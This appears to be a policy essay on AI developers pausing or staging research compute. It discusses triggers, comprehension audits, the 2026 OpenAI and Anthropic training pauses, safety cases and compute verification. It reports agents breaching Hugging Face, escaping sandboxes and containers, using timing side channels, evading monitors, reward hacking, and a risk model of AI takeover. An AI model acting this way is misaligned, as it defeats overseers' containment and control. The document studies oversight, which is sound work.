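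Lermen's deeper objection is that a trustworthy AI overseer has to come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He expects automation to help that research less than it helps capabilities research, because honesty is harder to measure than coding ability. Anthropic's figures are slight evidence against this. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of all compute the company used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the compute used for the AI-driven part. The company's agents were therefore not neglecting safety work, though these shares don't measure whether the work succeeded.

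### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated separately and published its account in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

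The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had carried it out until 20 July, a week after it ended. The company then paused some of its training, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

The agents were taking a test, not doing research, so the incident is only indirect evidence about automated research. But it shows that isolation can fail without the developer noticing, and that large numbers of agents can work together in ways nobody intended. Monitoring each agent separately might reveal little wrong in most transcripts. Anthropic says it designed its own monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across many agents.

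A developer should stop and investigate after an incident like this, but it cannot use such incidents as its main trigger for stopping, because oversight has already failed by the time one occurs.

### How much research AI leads

A better trigger would measure automation before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published such a measure, which grades research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which the company calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

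IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the AL ratings. The increase may therefore reflect the grader's judgement as well as real change. It could also exaggerate the change, because a modest improvement in Claude would have moved many tasks to AL4 if they were just below it in February.

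OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation, whereas before June they had worked fewer total hours than people. But over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

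Both companies reported their own figures and relied on AI systems to judge the work. METR had outside researchers at Anthropic until late October. It more recently found that AI there mainly assists people, which is broadly consistent with the companies' figures.

A fall in the rate of human intervention is ambiguous evidence about oversight. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier, which could mean that Claude has improved or that the staff are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the published measures tests whether staff understand the work, and that neither company has said at what value it would impose limits.

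### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues want to test understanding directly through "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work but would have to explain it themselves. They would get little notice, so it would be hard for them to learn just before the audit what they should have understood when they approved the work.

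The auditors would expect different depths of understanding for different matters:

- For the design, the behaviour of the software and the decisions made along the way, at least one person must be able to answer any question thoroughly.
- For the findings and the analysis of results, someone must show good familiarity and proper care.
- For the causes of a model's behaviour, staff need to know no more than the field as a whole does.

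A stricter rule on the causes of behaviour would fail every team, because nobody fully understands how large models produce their answers.

A team that failed would have to pause development of that piece of work until it had corrected the deficiency. Until then, the company could not release or internally use any system that depended on the work. After repeated failures, a whole division would lose its right to release systems. Bodkin and colleagues would apply these penalties to the organisation and forbid it to discipline individuals, so that staff have less reason to hide what they don't know.

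Auditors could examine only a sample of the research. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, and if 1% would fail, they need 230 for even a 90% chance. A company would soon learn if its staff had widely lost track of their research, but it could easily miss one badly understood experiment among hundreds. Auditors could improve their chances by choosing work that looks neglected, such as agents' work that people spent little time inspecting, according to records.

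Nobody has tried these audits at a leading developer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, a small expense for a company that spends billions on research. But even if every team passed, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of its projects would fail. The auditors might also depend on the company for money or access. And a team can understand its work perfectly and still build something dangerous, so a developer would need a separate trigger for pausing, based on capabilities.

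### Proposed triggers

In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson considers AI very dangerous if it can make a developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the compute needed to train a given model halved every 12 months in that period, it would halve every four months at the faster pace. He wants developers to pause at an earlier warning sign unless they already have strong protections, including security against theft by governments and a requirement that an outside body approve major decisions.

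The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defined two levels of AI self-improvement. The table lists these levels alongside other proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Forethought, danger level | AI could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23 |
| Forethought, early warning | Three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months, plausibly because of AI |
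| Anthropic | Overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
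| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | Companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI |
| Bodkin and colleagues | The people responsible for a piece of research cannot explain important parts of it |

Even a numerical threshold like Anthropic's is hard to apply. According to thezvi, the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and METR later estimated 1.9, with a margin of error that extended well above and below two. Infobae reports that METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes later speed-ups look larger. Anthropic's definition partly guards against this by using the fastest earlier rate for comparison.

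Anthropic's threshold also counts all progress in capabilities, including progress from more training compute, while Davidson's counts only software progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to speed up by more than total progress does. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year (2.3 doublings) and algorithmic efficiency threefold (1.6 doublings), which makes 3.9 doublings in all. At 1.9 times that pace, the total is 7.4 doublings. Subtracting the 2.3 from training compute leaves 5.1, so software is improving 3.2 times as fast as before. If efficiency had been growing sixfold a year, software would be improving 2.7 times as fast.

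By this rough calculation, a company just short of Anthropic's threshold could already be near Davidson's danger level. The calculation assumes that test scores rise in step with effective compute and that industry-wide growth rates apply to Anthropic. It also uses the pace of 2024–25 as its baseline, rather than that of 2020–23. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, software would improve about 1.7 times as fast. Still, developers that adopted "a doubling" as their trigger could stop at very different points.

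Staff productivity is even harder to turn into a trigger. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed Anthropic's view that overall progress would double only after AI raised productivity about ten times more than it already had. Staff were then reporting a fourfold gain, so Anthropic's view implied a threshold of about 40-fold. The paper's guess was that a fivefold acceleration of researchers' work would be enough. By October staff were reporting a 12-fold gain in informal polls, well above the fivefold threshold but far below the 40-fold one.

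OpenAI's lower level seems close to the research intern that the company says it has built, though the two definitions differ. Research at the Critical level would already be moving five times as fast as in 2024, which is very late to begin a pause meant to preserve oversight.

Automated Coder has a different weakness. No company will fire its engineers to find out whether it has reached the milestone, so auditors would have to ask managers what they would do. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for the milestone from 2027 to 2030. In one of the group's examples, with development at full speed, AI takes another 18 months to outperform top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. That would leave some time to act. But the milestone concerns coding, and staff could lose track of the research well before AI can replace every engineer.

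Some researchers doubt that any red line can work. Bodkin and colleagues cite an interview study in which one researcher said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. A developer could respond by using several triggers together, for example by stopping if too many teams failed their audits or if progress passed a set speed, whichever came first.

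### Leaving time to act

A trigger also has to allow for the time that people need to respond. Suppose the relevant capability doubles every four months, and a developer takes three months to confirm a warning and agree on what to do. In that time, the capability grows by a factor of

2^(3/4) = 1.7

To stop at the danger level, the developer must set its trigger at about 60% of that level. The next table shows how this percentage changes with the pace of progress and the speed of the decision.

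| Capability doubles every | Decision takes 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| 4 months | 84% | 60% | 35% |
| 2 months | 71% | 35% | 13% |

Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. If the danger level were a task of 160 hours, roughly a month of a person's working time, a trigger set to be reached three months before that would be about 95 hours. But METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, close to the most its tests could measure. A developer relying on those tests could not have told whether a model had reached 95 hours.

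Measurement also takes time. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks. A developer that needed such an investigation before its three-month decision would have to set the trigger at about 38% of the danger level.

Averaging progress over long periods adds a further delay. Davidson's early warning is triggered by three years of progress in 18 months, so that a brief lucky streak does not set it off. If AI suddenly tripled the pace of software progress, the 18-month total would take nine months to reach three years' worth. Where AI is very likely the cause, he suggests a threshold of one year's progress in six months, which would take three months to trigger. Davidson recognises this problem and wants developers to test directly whether AI can do research on its own. A company might list ten research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them could not greatly accelerate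 its work.

Developers also cannot rely on forecasts of how much time they have. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

An early trigger may stop research that would have been harmless. The developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how it will respond, because a faster response allows a later trigger. If it can act within a week of a warning, and the capability doubles every four months, it can set the trigger at about 96% of the danger level.

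### Compute as a trigger and as a place to act

Compute alone is a poor trigger for a pause. The number of chips a developer uses doesn't show whether people understand the work running on them. A developer could lose oversight without adding chips if its agents became more productive, and another could safely double its compute to serve more customers. A trigger based on growth in training compute would also have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

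The amount of agent work per employee is a more relevant measure. At OpenAI, it rose within a few months from less than one agent workday per human workday to 3.1. An increase like that could prompt auditors to look more closely, though it would not show that anyone had lost control.

Compute is much more useful once another sign has appeared. Managers can withhold chips before they know which agent or experiment caused the problem, and the effect is immediate. On the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. If a failed audit led to weeks of argument about what a team understood, the company could withhold compute in the meantime.

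The limit has to be broad, however. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking ability. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But OpenAI found that an increase for other models offset about 85% of that reduction, so total use for reinforcement learning hardly changed. If the purpose is to let reviewers catch up, a limit on one model could leave them with almost as much new work as before.

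## Releasing compute in stages, and the training pauses of 2026

A developer that withholds compute must also decide when to release it. In a staged release, the developer sets the terms in advance and gives researchers the compute in portions.

### How staged release works

Suppose a developer is about to open a data centre with 100,000 chips and wants to give them to its researchers in five batches. For each batch, it would go through four steps.

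1. The developer fixes the number of chips and what researchers may use them for, such as training one new model or running a set number of research agents.
2. It writes down the evidence it will require before it releases the next tranche. This might include tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts by AI agents to break out of their containment, and audits of whether staff understand their own research.
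3. Researchers use the tranche, and evaluators test the resulting models and safeguards.
4. Someone with the authority to refuse examines the results and either releases the next tranche or withholds it. In the meantime, withheld chips can serve customers or do safety research.

Under staged release, extra compute stays unavailable until somebody approves it, so researchers have to wait if the tests take longer than expected. Slow decisions are therefore less dangerous than in an ordinary pause, where research continues until somebody stops it. But agents can still improve algorithms on the chips they already have.

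Evaluators can test only existing models, but the decision to release more compute concerns the models it will produce. Smaller tranches make those models easier to predict but require more reviews. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, while Anthropic's first safety policy used a factor of four. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the first rule requires tests about every three months and the second about every six. One criticism of the longer interval was that models had fully acquired some new abilities over a fivefold increase in compute, so capabilities could change a great deal between tests.

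Tranches of equal size don't increase compute by equal proportions. If the new chips were the developer's only research chips, the second tranche of 20,000 would double its research compute, but the fifth would add only a quarter. To increase compute by about half at each step, the developer could start with 20,000 chips and raise the total to 30,000, 45,000, 67,000 and finally 100,000.

A developer could also define the stages by capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes such a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Whenever a company's models were about to pass a set level of capability, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough. The main measure of capability would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined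 with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The number of chips is much easier to measure, but it is a weaker indicator of danger. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce their limits.

### Who could release the next tranche

The simplest option is to let the developer's own managers decide whether a run goes ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for approving its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the reviewers include a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto a run. Performance reviews for the leaders responsible for a run also cover its safety.

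A veto is stronger than a vote because it lets the most worried reviewer stop the run alone. But all the reviewers work for a company that wants the run to go ahead. A board committee would be somewhat more independent, though it would still depend on managers for most of its information. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

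Governments or licensed outside bodies could hold the authority instead. In November, Dario Amodei proposed that they test frontier models and that regulators be able to block internal training, as well as commercial releases, when the risk is unacceptable. Outsiders lose less by refusing to release compute, but they know less about the research and would probably decide more slowly. A developer could also split the authority so that its own safety staff could withhold compute immediately but only an outside body could release it again.

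### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld compute from some of their most advanced work in 2026. Neither was following a staged-release plan, but their pauses show what developers can stop and for how long.

OpenAI's first pauses followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring.

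The possibility that Astra had critical hacking ability added to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety policy required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it trained at a smaller scale to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

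This sequence resembles staged release, since OpenAI used small runs to decide whether a large one could proceed. The main difference is that OpenAI wrote the stricter requirements while the large run was waiting. A company that sets its conditions during a pause can choose ones it expects to meet soon.

The hold did not noticeably reduce OpenAI's research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Most of the chips freed from Astra's training had also gone to other models. The hold showed that OpenAI could withhold compute from a particular run, but it did not show whether the company could do the same for its research as a whole.

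### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused some of its training after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The company disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside groups and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped using its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning on unreleased models. An environment is a set of practice tasks and the software in which a model attempts them.

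During the pause, Anthropic built an automated classifier to detect attempts to escape an environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed an updated classifier. Anthropic did not say how much of its compute the pause affected.

Outsiders had little way to follow this. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic described its own pause, but most of the work had already resumed by then.

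Anthropic had also intervened in training in February, when it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic returned to a saved copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. If a developer keeps such copies and notices a problem quickly, it can undo a bad stage without losing much training.

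In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was creating new ones faster than it could check them. Training did not have to stop. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated each one only after fixing it. At about the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work. These rules resemble staged release more than the August pause did, although they applied to environments and staff instead of chips.

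### The September pause and the January delay

OpenAI began another pause on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause was broader than the summer one. It covered training, evaluation and internal use of the company's most capable models, so it presumably also stopped any research agents running on them.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their containers, move between systems and reach the live internet. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, some also passed information between isolated environments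 through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes could remain, and the company accepts that more capable models may find new ones. Outsiders could not judge the decision to resume when OpenAI made it, because the company published its account on 23 October, three weeks after resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every flaw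 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and had gone beyond what users authorised. This was a separate decision about a different model (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI still planned to use the same base model for more training, so the cancellation did not restrict research compute.

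Anthropic's latest delay had a different cause from the others. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he wanted time to improve the security of the company's model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 more employees to safety projects and has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

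This decision is the closest of these to a compute checkpoint, because Anthropic held back a large training run before it began, rather than after something went wrong. But the January start date counts as a release condition only if the company is willing to delay the run further if the safeguards are not ready.

| Developer and time | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
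| Anthropic, February | Reward hacking in one run | The run went back to an earlier copy | Three days of training lost | Changed environments |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to the environments | About a month | New review of every fixed environment |
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger containment and wider monitoring |
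| OpenAI, August | The same incident, and possible critical hacking ability | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised access during tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | New classifier, and manual review for some |
| OpenAI, September | Model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Fixes after attacks by AI agents, and no live internet |
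| Anthropic, November | Higher safety standard, with no incident | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Compute thresholds triggered none of these pauses. Most followed an incident or other misbehaviour, and OpenAI's concern about Astra came from tests of its hacking ability. Most were also short (eleven days is about 3% of a year), and the pauses covered only part of each company's work.

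Still, two competing companies voluntarily stopped valuable work and accepted delays. It is therefore realistic to expect that managers can meet a checkpoint's main technical requirement, which is to withhold chips from chosen work and keep them withheld. It is much less certain that a company would do this for six months with no recent incident to justify it.

### Safety cases as a condition for release

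The strictest release condition in use is probably a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for the systems they deploy. A safety case for a tranche of compute would need to contain an argument that the developer can safely use those chips for the planned work.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

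The documents would cover three kinds of protection:

- Alignment training should make bad behaviour less likely. Developers would look for flawed environments and track whether models recognise tests, with set levels at which a run must stop.
- Containment should limit what a model can reach. Developers would repeatedly attack their own systems and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.
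- Monitoring should catch what the other two miss. If nobody answers a priority alert within a fixed time, the run pauses automatically.

Another staff member then writes a dissent report, pointing out any weaknesses in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it before the senior reviewers decide. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

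OpenAI had already introduced some of this in August. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. A developer might therefore need to reserve part of each tranche for monitoring, or about a sixth if the whole tranche is used to run monitored agents.

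The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, so they leave out research agents. OpenAI later said it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release to customers. A review of internal use could also limit how many agents the company may run. One way to test readiness at that stage is to replay situations in which a model has misbehaved and check whether new monitors catch it, as OpenAI did before restoring staff access to a model built for long tasks. The monitors caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity.

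None of these rules ties approval to an amount of compute. A team could get approval for a run and later make it much larger, unless the safety case stated a maximum. Staged release would require a stated maximum and a new safety case for any chips beyond it.

### Minimum safeguards

A developer could instead release compute once it has a short list of protections in place. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) proposes four for companies whose AI agents do much of the research:

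- Staff thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems, even when AI does the work.
- The company can detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting training runs that nobody authorised.
- It quickly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks from new internal uses of AI.
- Its security is strong enough to prevent people or AI systems from stealing its most important software.

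Staged release needs the second protection, because limiting researchers' compute achieves little if agents can start their own runs unnoticed. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer should not assume that it would notice such runs.

These four protections provide less evidence than a safety case about whether a particular model is safe, but they are easier to check. They would suit the early tranches, when the developer's models are still fairly weak. Someone would still have to turn them into tests that a company can fail. "Thoroughly understand", for instance, could mean passing the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

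### A limit on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would base the decision on risk. Several outside groups, each with the same access to a company as an employee, would estimate the danger from its operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a maximum. Under staged release, a company could use its next tranche of compute only if the assessed risk would stay below that maximum.

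The group's example covers the 18 months that it supposes AI would need, at full speed, to get from fully automated coding to outperforming top human experts. Development at that speed would carry a 75% chance of AI irreversibly taking control. The risk limit might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Dividing this risk among three companies gives each of them roughly 1% a month. If the monthly risks are independent of one another, the total after 17 months is

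1 − (1 − 0.01)^(3 × 17) = 0.40

But a monthly limit on risk does not cap the total, which grows if slower progress adds months. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months, three companies each running a 1% risk per month would bring the total risk to about 60%. Keeping the total to 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.6% per company. A regulator should therefore set the total first and derive the monthly limit from it. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would allow more than 1% in the most dangerous months.

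The group admits that even a 1% risk is enormously high. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and an aircraft accident would do far less harm than AI taking control. But the group thinks companies might find 1% extremely hard to achieve while capabilities are changing so fast. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to a data centre.

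Unlike a fixed compute limit, releasing compute in stages rewards companies for being careful. A company could earn its next tranche of compute by choosing a less efficient but safer design or by spending more on monitoring. It could also move faster when it had good evidence of safety, which would leave more time to use capable AI for safety research.

This approach depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press them for low estimates and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could withstand that pressure. The assessors also could not rely on experience to correct their estimates. If the true risk were 2% a month at each of three companies, twice the limit, there would still be a 48% chance of a year passing without disaster, and everyone might conclude that the low estimates had been right.

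Averaging can hide a real danger that only one assessor has found, a problem that OpenAI's vetoes avoid. If four assessors put a company's risk at 0.4% and a fifth puts it at 3%, the equally weighted average is 0.92% and the company may proceed. A government could require an explanation whenever one estimate is far above the rest. It could also choose and pay the assessors itself. That would reduce pressure from companies, but officials could still abuse the process, since nobody can prove that a judgement about risk was biased.

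For this reason, a risk limit probably works better alongside a compute limit than in place of one. The developer would need a favourable risk assessment to receive the next tranche of compute, and even if that assessment were badly wrong, the developer would receive only that tranche.

### Compute overhang

If a developer keeps buying chips during a long pause but withholds them from research, the unused compute builds up and can cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. This buildup is called compute overhang. The table shows how far research compute could rise above its level before the pause if the developer released everything at once.

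| Length of pause | Jump if total compute doubles every 7 months | Jump if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |
| 6 weeks | 1.15 times | 1.08 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 8 times |

The effect is negligible for pauses as short as those of 2026. After a year it is large enough to matter, and after three years the developer could begin experiments far beyond anything its staff had overseen.

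After the jump, the developer has as many chips as it would have had without a pause, but less accumulated research. The danger is that a change which would have taken a year happens in a day, and that the extra chips also run more research agents. If the software feedback loop is close to sustaining itself, this could start a rapid acceleration. But the developer has had a year to prepare, and whether the pause was worthwhile depends on how much oversight improved in that time.

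One remedy is to release the chips gradually. Suppose total compute doubles every seven months, so that after a year's pause the developer could use 3.3 times as much compute for research as it does. If it then lets research compute double every three and a half months, research catches up after another year. In general, a developer that increases research compute at twice the normal growth rate takes as long to catch up as the pause lasted. If each doubling requires a safety case, the developer can stop again when it finds a problem.

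Better algorithms can also accumulate during a pause if researchers keep finding them but don't yet use them in training. A developer can start using these in stages too. Anthropic says it now assesses whether important algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them to train models.

Using the chips to serve customers makes a pause cheaper but does not remove the overhang. Buying chips more slowly would do more to reduce it, although investors might keep paying for chips if they expected the pause to end soon.

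Gradual release works only while somebody has the authority to ration compute. If an international agreement collapsed, each country could use everything it had accumulated. The AI Futures Project's plan *AI 2040* therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the parties lose their accumulated compute if the agreement fails. This would remove much of the reward for breaking the agreement. But each government would have to believe that the destruction would really happen, and accept that a false alarm might destroy its extremely valuable stock of chips.

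### Anthropic's change of policy on pauses

All of these conditions depend on a developer refusing itself compute when they are not met. Anthropic once made a general promise of this kind in its public safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models' capabilities. A new version dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Anthropic now makes no promise to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

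The company's main reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The earlier policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop important commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Supporters of the change inside the company also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

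According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new policy includes a public Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" but not hard commitments. The company will also publish a risk report every three to six months. If AI capabilities double every four months, they could grow 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold between reports.

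The change matters particularly for automated research. Anthropic has said it may be about to reach its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. When it does, the policy commits it to pursue the relevant goals in the roadmap, but does not require it to withhold compute until it has achieved them.

Anthropic has nevertheless paused some training and delayed its next model since it dropped the promise, so a company can pause without a commitment to do so. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company's leaders think it worthwhile. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block unsafe training fits the reasons Anthropic gave in February, because such a law would also apply to its American competitors.

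## Checking how a developer uses its compute

One objection to a compute checkpoint is that outsiders cannot see what a company does with its chips. They can already find out roughly how many chips the company has, where they are, and how busy they are. But a limit on research depends on knowing what work the chips are doing, which is the hardest of these to find out.

### Number, activity and purpose

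Chips are fairly easy to count. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure compute by its speed, its memory and the links between devices, and that only a few companies have much of it. Estimates from public information are still rough. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, for example, spans a wide range. Governments have some better records. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule that the US Commerce Department published in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Those reports don't cover chips that stay in the US.

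A company may also use a data centre that it does not own. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) discusses how the accounting firm EY examined whether a large data centre venture in Louisiana belonged on Meta's balance sheet. The answer depended on who had the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's finances, and on contracts that the public cannot read. An auditor of compute would have to include any chips that the company uses, whoever owns them, even though an accountant may have good reasons to leave such a venture off the company's books.

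Electricity records show roughly how busy a data centre is, because chips draw much more power when they are working. The records would be enough to check a complete shutdown, but they show very little about what the chips are being used for. Training a model and running one involve much the same arithmetic, although in large training runs many chips constantly exchange data, which an inspector could detect on the network. Research agents are harder to identify, because they may be copies of the same model that serves customers. Their work differs in who asked for it and how the results are used, so an auditor has to track people and projects as well as machines.

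The boundary between research and ordinary use is also becoming less clear. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. The largest group, 393 papers, covers improvement during use. A system might rewrite its own instructions, tools and stored memory while it works for a customer. If no training run takes place, a log that records only whether customer data feeds into training would miss the improvement. Chen and colleagues think measurement good enough for governance is the most neglected part of the field.

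### How verified disclosures would work

The AI Futures Project proposes a verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute and an independent auditor checks the report. Larsen and Dean describe the procedure in some detail.

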